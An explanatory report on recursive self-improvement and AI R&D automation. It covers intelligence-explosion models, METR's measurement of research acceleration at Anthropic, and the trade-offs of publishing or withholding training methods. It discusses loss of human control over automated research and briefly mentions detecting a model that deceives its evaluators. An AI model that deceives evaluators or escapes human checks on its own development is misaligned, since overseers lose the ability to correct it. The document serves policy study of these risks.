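# Who decides whether AI research that speeds up AI development is published or deployed

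## What is AI research that speeds up AI, and what is there to decide about it?

Accelerating research is work whose result would speed up the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a better training method lets a company get a stronger model out of the same chips, and an AI agent that can write and run experiments lets the same staff test more ideas in a week. Most of this research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Two labs that come up throughout the debate are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At present, people who work for the lab usually decide whether such research goes ahead and who gets to use or read the result.

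The worry behind the question goes back at least to 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that a smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) quote him at the start of *When AI Builds AI*, their report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Three terms related to his idea have since come into use, and people often confuse them.

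AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do instead of people. (Toner and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds the work up.) Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies that label even where humans do almost all of the work and the gains soon fade. Some labs use it only for systems that improve themselves with no human involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. This difference is one reason company statements about how close recursive self-improvement is are hard to compare. An intelligence explosion is the disputed outcome in which recursive self-improvement compresses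 years of AI progress into months or less. Someone can accept that recursive self-improvement in the loose sense has begun and still doubt that an explosion will follow.

### A coding tool or a researcher

Toner and colleagues split a lab's work into two kinds of task. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design the experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get scarce computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with the engineering. One lab employee at the workshop described using AI to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by hand, though he had made the decision to create them himself.

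A person using an AI coding tool still makes every important choice and can stop at any of them. When an AI system selects the research direction, picks and runs the experiments, and acts on the results, that chance to stop is gone unless somebody deliberately restores it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers partly by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, a person who audits the outcomes of an automatic score, or nobody. In nearly all the published work, a human still does the auditing. Chen, Wang and Qu caution that outsiders see only as much of the labs' practice as the labs publish.

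### One training improvement, four decisions

Suppose a small team at a frontier lab thinks of a change to how models learn, and a cheap trial suggests it would give the same performance with half the computing power.

The lab must first choose whether to pursue it. A trial on a small model proves little, so somebody has to give the team enough chips for a large one, ahead of other projects. For a single idea this is probably ordinary budgeting, but across hundreds of ideas it becomes a choice about how fast to go. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it treats the largest version of this choice as open, at least officially. The Los Angeles Times quotes its statement that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

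If the large trial works, the lab can train its next model with the method and then use that model in its own research. A lab's use of a model for its own work is called internal deployment, and the public may not learn of it for months. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often use new models in their work before the public gets them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, known to outside reviewers as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Staff were already using the most capable internal model on their own projects.

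The next decision is whether to publish the method. A paper would let other scientists check the result, but it would also let every competitor halve its costs. Anthropic faced a real decision of this sort in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, finished a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the public version and used it heavily. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons may be sincere, but because both favor withholding the details, outsiders can't tell how much the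 safety concern influenced the cuts.

Last, the lab decides whether to release the model, as a paid service or as weights that anyone can download. This decision is separate from publication, since a lab can sell access to the model while keeping the training method secret, or publish the method without releasing the model.

If the only safety check is at release, it comes after the lab has used the computing power that proved the method, and the model may have spent months helping to build its successor. The lab has already gained whatever acceleration the improvement offered. If it keeps the model for itself, the check never happens. A release check can still help prevent misuse by the public, but it leaves the decisions to pursue the method and to use it internally entirely to the company that gains from both. Some labs' own safety frameworks try to cover part of that gap with capability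 thresholds for AI research.

### How much of the work AI systems do now

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which says that, as of May, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged (accepted) into the company's working software. Chen and colleagues repeat the number with the qualifier "reportedly". The figure does not show who decided that the code should be written, and the same essay describes the choice of research problems as the remaining bottleneck. Writing code faster also shifts delays to other steps. Human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

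A second Anthropic figure relates more closely to research. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The Los Angeles Times explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a human still supervises. The share was 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

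That same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern". The Los Angeles Times reports that the company defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes a level of ability, not a share of the total work, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

All three claims are self-reported, and their errors could run in either direction. In May 2026 METR reviewed the research-automation part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration",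 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### When the loop would feed itself

Even complete automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson show why with a simple model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI systems do all the research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas are found first, so each doubling takes more research than the one before.

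A single number, r, measures the contest. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research effort ever spent on the problem. If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency twice.

For efficiency to double, cumulative research input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But twice as many AI researchers now share the work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. That factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so the doublings get faster. They get slower when r is below 1 and keep an even pace when r is exactly 1, which is ordinary exponential growth.

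The table is an illustration and no forecast. It supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days.

| Value of r | Each doubling's length, relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | about 121 days |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | about 296 days |

Even with r at 0.7, software efficiency would double five times within ten months, a 32-fold gain, before progress tails off. This would happen when AI systems were already good enough to do all the research. A policy that prepares only for r above 1 would not cover this period.

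Nobody knows the true value of r. Eth and Davidson draw on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which related gains in efficiency to growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition the middle estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4; for computer chess it was 0.8. Eth and Davidson added gains that such efficiency measures miss, which put r for AI software at perhaps 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers' computing power was also growing over the period and may explain some of the progress. The revised range includes values on both sides of the tipping point. Their conclusion that a software-driven explosion is "at least decently likely" therefore rests on judgement about how well automated researchers could economise on experiments.

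Training time is the other obstacle. If every new generation of model needs a training run of several months, doubling times cannot keep shrinking. Eth and Davidson answer that a lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it might make runs a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model larger. That would work for a while. The simple model predicts that growth heads for infinity at a fixed date when r is above 1, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is impossible unless the time for one trip around the loop falls rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without that.

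### Is progress already speeding up?

The best evidence that AI development is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study that Anthropic redacted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025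 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, along with its warning that this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The case against is mostly about measurement. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI training works best, and progress in the baseline years may have been unusually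 slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could fairly have argued that there was one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models show otherwise, but outsiders cannot test them.

Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model give a far higher estimate. They say they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to informal polls and interviews that The Indian Express describes. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 shows why workers' sense of their own speed is a poor guide to the company's speed. A person can finish the coding in an hour and then wait days for a training run or a colleague's review.

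Some acceleration at Anthropic looks more likely than not on this evidence, but its size is uncertain, and nobody has done a comparable study of another lab with the same access. The evidence does not show that r is above 1. Staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assistance, with people still running the research, and a one-time doubling of pace from better tools would look the same at this stage as the start of a runaway loop. Forecasts that go further rely on extending the recent trend. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, which assumes that AI will take over the remaining human tasks as easily as it took over the earlier ones. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the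 analysis of them.

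## Does withholding a result slow AI progress?

Sam McCandlish's worry about "handing out a roadmap" assumes that Anthropic's competitors would go slower without one, and they probably would for some months. But a lab that keeps a better training method secret can still train with it, so the most advanced models may improve as fast as before. Secrecy more clearly widens the gap between that lab and everyone else.

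### What openness does to the pace

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes a lab choosing to publish from a rule that makes every lab publish. When a single lab publishes, other researchers get the idea for free and waste less effort duplicating it, while their reasons for investing in research hardly change. Bostrom guesses that this speeds up progress, especially when the work is theoretical or is a process innovation (a better way of making something). A new training method fits the definition of a process innovation well.

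The effect of a rule requiring firms to share their results is harder to predict. Firms that can't keep an idea to themselves may spend less on finding new ones. They would still have some reasons to invest, because copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and because talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. The effect of an industry-wide norm of secrecy is also uncertain, because labs would duplicate each other's work, but each discovery would be worth more to the lab that made it.

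In either case he expects only a modest effect on speed, and he gives more weight to how close the race is. If every lab has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in chips and data, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose making an advanced system controllable takes six months of work after the system is finished. A lab with a year's lead can stop and do that work, but a lab with a two-month lead can't unless it is willing to let a less careful developer go first. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower.

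Bostrom's main reason for withholding results is to give the leader room to be careful, more than to delay AI's arrival. Nothing forces the leader to use that room for safety, however. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues accept a similar argument for secrecy but say it depends on the leading labs being relatively responsible.

Withholding an idea many years before advanced AI arrives also achieves little, because the idea would have spread by then anyway. A lab could therefore publish its research at first and withhold it later. But Bostrom notes that openness a lab can reverse doesn't reassure anyone that it will share the benefits in the end.

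### Why the theory of misuse only partly fits

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) deals with a different harm, deliberate misuse. It compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, and whether attackers have the skill and money to use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply an idea but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders have a fix and how easily it can reach everyone. A software company can often patch a bug within weeks and send out the fix automatically, but there is no such patch for the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which criminals exploited when they used synthetic speech to impersonate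 a chief executive on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave structural risks from the spread of technology out of their analysis, and a faster race is a risk of that kind. The readers who matter for that risk are other frontier labs. These labs have the chips to use a new training method and often the staff to find it themselves. That puts them near the upper edge of the "Goldilocks zone", the range of actors who can use a published result but couldn't have found it on their own. A paper may save them only time. Code helps less capable actors most, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Publishing the idea and withholding the code would therefore do little to slow a rival lab, even if it stopped some amateurs.

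Attackers and defenders are also harder to tell apart, because the same lab can use a training method both for safety research and to build a stronger model. The closest thing to a defender is perhaps anyone who needs time to prepare, such as a regulator or an outside safety researcher. Publishing a safety insight helps them, but they may have less time if a lab publishes a faster training method.

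The largest difference between withholding AI research and withholding dangerous biology research is that an AI method can speed up progress without leaking. A biologist who withholds the recipe for a pathogen normally has no wish to use it, but a lab that withholds a training method probably uses it in its next model. Keeping the method secret therefore doesn't stop its most capable user from using it to advance AI.

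One part of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework applies well to research that speeds up AI development. Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". A single paper might save rivals a few weeks, but if every lab publishes because it thinks its own paper makes no difference, the savings from hundreds of papers add up.

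### Slowing some research and not the rest

Withholding everything would also slow work on making AI safe. Differential technology development is meant to avoid this by delaying technologies that raise a risk and bringing forward those that lower it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose it as one consideration for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). In a forum post about the preprint, they credit the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The approach requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

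It is hard to predict whether research that speeds up AI development will help safety more than capability. Bostrom observes that basic AI research mostly produces general techniques. A method that halves training costs also halves the cost of training a safer model, and an AI research agent can look for dangerous flaws or for ways to make the next model stronger. Other results are easier to sort. A test that catches a model deceiving its evaluators would help safety far more than capability, and Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also expects safety researchers to share their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would mostly speed up other AI research.

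A lab can therefore publish its safety results and withhold its training methods without contradicting itself. Many results fall between these two categories, and the lab that classifies them has a financial interest in the decision.

### How a withheld method gets out

A rival may find a withheld result independently, but there is better evidence for copying than for independent rediscovery. In 2019 OpenAI publicly described its text generator GPT-2 but delayed release of the largest versions. Two master's students at Brown University replicated it from OpenAI's description to show that partial publication was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that a range of actors could recreate a model from a research paper, but very few outside AI research could have had the original insight. Independent discoveries by two secretive labs are hard to count because the second lab has the same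 reasons to keep quiet as the first.

Partial disclosure can also show rivals which research directions are promising. Wasil and colleagues think the release of GPT-3 in 2020 probably sped up the spread of similar models through publicity and open-source tools as well as through its technical insights. They also think the Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, may have enabled more groups to build strong language models. These are judgements about what would have happened otherwise, so they can't be tested directly.

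Ideas spread between labs when staff and interns move, a route Bostrom calls important, though he doesn't estimate how much spreads this way. A researcher who changes employer may leave every file behind and still remember which experiments failed, which can save the new employer a lot of computing power. The risk of a withheld method spreading this way presumably rises with the number of people in the lab who know it.

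A thief who copies internal documents or code may get the method itself, while one who copies a model's weights gets a model that can help with research but not the method for training its successor. The number of known thefts is only a minimum, because some victims never notice and others choose not to disclose them.

The last route is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. A competitor can pay for ordinary access to a model and collect a large number of its answers to train on. This copies some of the model's ability without revealing how the first lab produced it. A lab that sells access to a model therefore lets competitors gain part of the benefit of its training method, even if it never publishes the method. If a lab only uses a model internally, outsiders can't distil it unless someone leaks its outputs.

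A lab may also find it much harder to keep the design of an AI research agent secret than the model inside it. Part of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and divides up its work. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that knowledge of how to build a scaffold spreads freely once it is out, and that building one often costs little compared with training a model.

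### How far apart the labs are

None of this gives a figure for how long a secret lasts, but two broader measurements by Epoch AI, both from 2024, give a sense of scale.

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, by Cottier, You and colleagues, compared the dates at which the best open and closed language models reached the same benchmark scores. The open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the benchmark. The comparison was made before most of today's reasoning models existed, so the range may not match the gap today.

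The gap between open and closed models also depends on how much computing power a user devotes to each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that raised a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. An open model can therefore match a closed model's score without its developer learning the closed lab's training method, while a developer that knows the method may still lag because it lacks chips. This makes the open-weight lag a poor measure of how long labs' methods stay secret.

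The other measurement is of algorithmic progress, the improvement in what a lab gets from the same computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). The data cover text prediction and end before AI systems did much of the research, so they may not describe the pace in late 2026.

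On the middle estimate, a method that halves training costs is worth about eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A rival without it could still improve in other ways or use twice as many chips, so withholding a single method probably does no more than handicap that rival. A lab that withheld everything for a year could gain a much larger advantage, though its rivals would be making discoveries too.

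### What a six-month embargo buys

Suppose a lab waits six months before publishing a method, as Google DeepMind reportedly does with some of its papers. The embargo delays a rival's access to the method until the rival rediscovers it or the six months end, whichever comes first.

If a rival's time to rediscovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m months, an embargo of D months delays the rival by an average of m × (1 − e^(−D/m)) months. This distribution assumes that the rival's chance of finding the method in the coming week is the same however long it has already been looking.

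If a lab withholds a result for 6 months, the delay to a rival depends on how soon the rival rediscovers it. If rediscovery takes 6 months on average, the rival has a 63% chance of finding the result before the embargo ends, and the average delay is 3.8 months. If it takes 12 months on average, the chance falls to 39% and the average delay rises to 4.7 months. These figures assume that the rate of rediscovery is constant over time.

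| Length of embargo | Average delay if rediscovery takes 6 months on average | Average delay if it takes 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 7.6 months |
| Never published | 6 months | 12 months |

Each extra month of embargo adds less delay than the one before, particularly when the idea is easy to find. Extending an embargo from 6 to 12 months adds 2.9 months of delay for the harder idea but only 1.4 months for the easier one.

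Leaks shorten these delays. Suppose there is also a constant chance that a departing employee or a thief gives the rival the method, with an average wait of 12 months. The six-month embargo then delays the rival by 3.1 months instead of 3.8, or by 3.8 instead of 4.7. Having more rivals also shortens the time the method stays secret. If four rivals search independently and each needs 12 months on average, the first succeeds after an average of 3 months. If that rival publishes immediately, the six-month embargo delays the others by only about 2.6 months.

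These assumptions are simplified. Researchers learn from failed attempts, and a hint in a product announcement could make rediscovery much more likely. The calculation also treats a published method as usable on the day it appears, although another team may need weeks to make it work. And a 4.7-month delay in getting one method would not delay AI progress by 4.7 months, because the rival has other ideas to pursue and the lab with the secret keeps working.

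### What secrecy costs

Outside scientists can't check work that they can't see. METR, for example, could judge Anthropic's public risk report because it had also seen the private version. A lack of outside checks may not matter much for a claim that training has become cheaper, because the lab will soon find out if it is wrong. Outside checks matter more for safety claims. Bostrom argues that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. He also suspects that outsiders would put relatively more of their effort into safety, because they have less to gain from a stronger product.

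Withholding results also slows safety research. Wasil and colleagues warn that strict secrecy can shut out people who would find flaws or red-team a system (attack it on purpose to expose its weaknesses). If a new training method causes a new kind of failure, researchers who only have older models may not see it until release.

Wasil and colleagues also point out that a lab can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. This is a good reason for a short delay when the danger is unclear. It is a weaker reason for withholding evidence that outsiders need now, because a warning that comes after a lab has trained and used a model can't change the decision to train or use it.

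*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to increase secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public. Legislators who judge the state of AI by released products may be months behind the people whose work they want to regulate. Most of this harm comes from hiding what models can do, and a lab could disclose that without explaining how it trained them. Bostrom makes the same distinction, arguing that better public planning requires knowledge of capabilities and plans, but rarely of code. The distinction is less clear for an account of why research is speeding up, which is what Anthropic redacted, because the methods are part of the cause.

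### Would openness about internal models calm the race?

Labs that overestimate each other may rush unnecessarily, and openness about internal AI models could prevent that. But a lab that learns a competitor is close behind may cut its safety work to stay ahead. Formal models support each argument under different conditions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. When µ is large, capability matters more to the outcome, so a team gains less by lowering safety. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

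The table applies their formulas to a race between two teams. The percentages are chances of disaster within the model and do not estimate the risk from real AI.

| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in this model, but a lab that tests its own models isn't completely ignorant, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns. In the first row, disclosure raises the risk because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. In the second row, where rivals are less hostile and cutting corners gains more, disclosure lowers the risk.

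In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a country slightly behind may still win. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Disclosure lets rivals relax when they are far apart, but it makes them cut safety drastically when they are close.

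AI development may be one of the exceptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as each generation of language models largely is. An intelligence explosion would make the race even more decisive, because a small lead could quickly become a large one. A lab that expects an intelligence explosion has reason to race hard against a close rival, even if that expectation is wrong. So the people most worried about runaway progress have the most reason to be careful about telling competitors exactly how far each of them has got. They also have a strong reason to tell a regulator, though none of these models includes one.

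There is a little evidence on how people behave when they can watch each other race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

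The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants facing a 60% maximum took unsafe steps about as often as those facing 90%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Every player could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show what secrecy would have done. A player's recklessness also couldn't harm anyone else, whereas an AI disaster could. Still, the results suggest that the content of a disclosure matters, since developers may be more likely to skip a safety test after learning that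 a rival has skipped one, and less likely after learning that a rival has paused.

Suppose a law required every lab to let researchers at other labs use its internally deployed models, which would go much further than telling them how good the models are. Automating research would then give a lab less of an advantage over its rivals, so it might invest less in automation. Outside safety teams could also examine the models. But lagging labs would immediately get better research tools, which would probably speed up the field at first. More labs would also be close to the front, and Bostrom expects that nobody can risk pausing in that situation. Labs would still want strong coding models, because customers pay for them.

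A leader might instead share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only for certain sizes of gap between them. What the leader shares also matters. In another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing a safety technique with such a laggard could lower the risk, but sharing a better training method could help it catch up and start using the risky technology.

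## Who decides what a lab publishes?

An AI company that finds a better training method can usually publish it or keep it secret without asking anyone outside the company. Through the 2010s, companies published much of this work. The field learned of the transformer, the design that made modern language models possible, from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017.

Shevlane's thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, explains why the habit of publishing was so strong. A paper at a leading conference brings status, and employers ask for such papers in job advertisements. Once a paper is out, its authors can demand a citation but have no say in how others use the idea. Anyone who thinks an idea is dangerous therefore has to act before publication.

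### The first promises to publish less

In its April 2018 Charter, adopted while it was still a nonprofit, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It didn't specify there how it would decide what to withhold or who would decide, and it didn't give commercial reasons for withholding research. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a race that leaves no time for safety precautions, but it didn't connect that concern to publishing its own research.

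The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In April, OpenAI's chief executive had set out five newer principles for the company, none of which covers publishing research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied how to keep advanced AI under control, went much further in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. MIRI was the first AI research group to give up the practice of publishing all its findings, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

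Soares feared that work meant to make AI safer could end up making it more capable. Some of MIRI's ideas might be like interval arithmetic, which puts bounds on the error in a calculation without speeding it up. MIRI would want to spread such ideas as widely as possible. Others might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but helped researchers discover methods that can. He thought it was very hard to know in advance which kind MIRI had found, and that finding out might require very long delays. He considered the fear less important if advanced AI was already close, because a new theory would have little time to influence it.

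MIRI had no product to protect, so it is the clearest case of a group that withheld research for fear of speeding up AI. Even so, Soares gave other reasons for the policy. Writing up half-formed ideas took time away from research, and he doubted outsiders would get much from them. Staff also reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to screen every idea for danger before sharing it with a colleague. Soares admitted the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems.

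Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful because it would generate data about the consequences of such a step. It could generate only limited data, because outsiders can't judge whether work they never saw was dangerous or whether secrecy improved it. MIRI later made policy and communications its main focus.

### What GPT-2 tested

OpenAI first applied its Charter clause to a prominent model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full model, the dataset and the training code (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

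OpenAI's stated reason was the risk of misuse, such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It saw slower AI progress as a drawback of control, writing that nobody could control research of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". MIRI, by contrast, had feared that openness would speed AI up.

OpenAI then moved to what it called staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019). This delayed the full model by just under nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI gave outside groups early access to the larger versions so that they could study them.

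The delay depended on other groups also holding back their models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI similarly held back their own large models, and nobody had yet released a full-size equivalent. But NVIDIA had already trained a version more than five times as large. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. One difficulty was that labs had to talk candidly about unreleased systems, often without knowing whom to contact at the other organisation.

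When OpenAI released the final and largest version of GPT-2, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. One argument for releasing this version was that readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, rating it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72.

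A lack of visible misuse could mean the danger was small, the delay gave people time to prepare, or nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI acknowledged it couldn't be aware of all threats. It also didn't report whether the delay had slowed any other lab's research. The best-known case of withholding in AI is therefore little help in deciding whether a lab should withhold a faster training method.

OpenAI had no commercial product to protect at the time, although the announcement brought it a lot of attention. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the original worry "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from how people use them.

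Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director in 2019, made a similar choice as head of Anthropic in April 2026, when he withheld the Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. Mint points out that Anthropic benefits if people believe its model is exceptional, and that it planned to charge participants in its cyber-defence programme five times the price of the previous model after an initial free period. Mint still took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined the programme. A competitor's participation can support a safety motive even when there is also a commercial one. A lab that withholds a training method can't easily offer such evidence, because it would have to show a competitor the method it wants to keep secret.

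### Shared advice, and then GPT-4

The GPT-2 episode led OpenAI to work on common rules with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. In a 2021 white paper Partnership on AI made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers, and should make it normal to discuss its possible consequences.
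- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project, and should praise staff who identify bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should make such discussion part of peer review, and should set up a separate process for risky papers.

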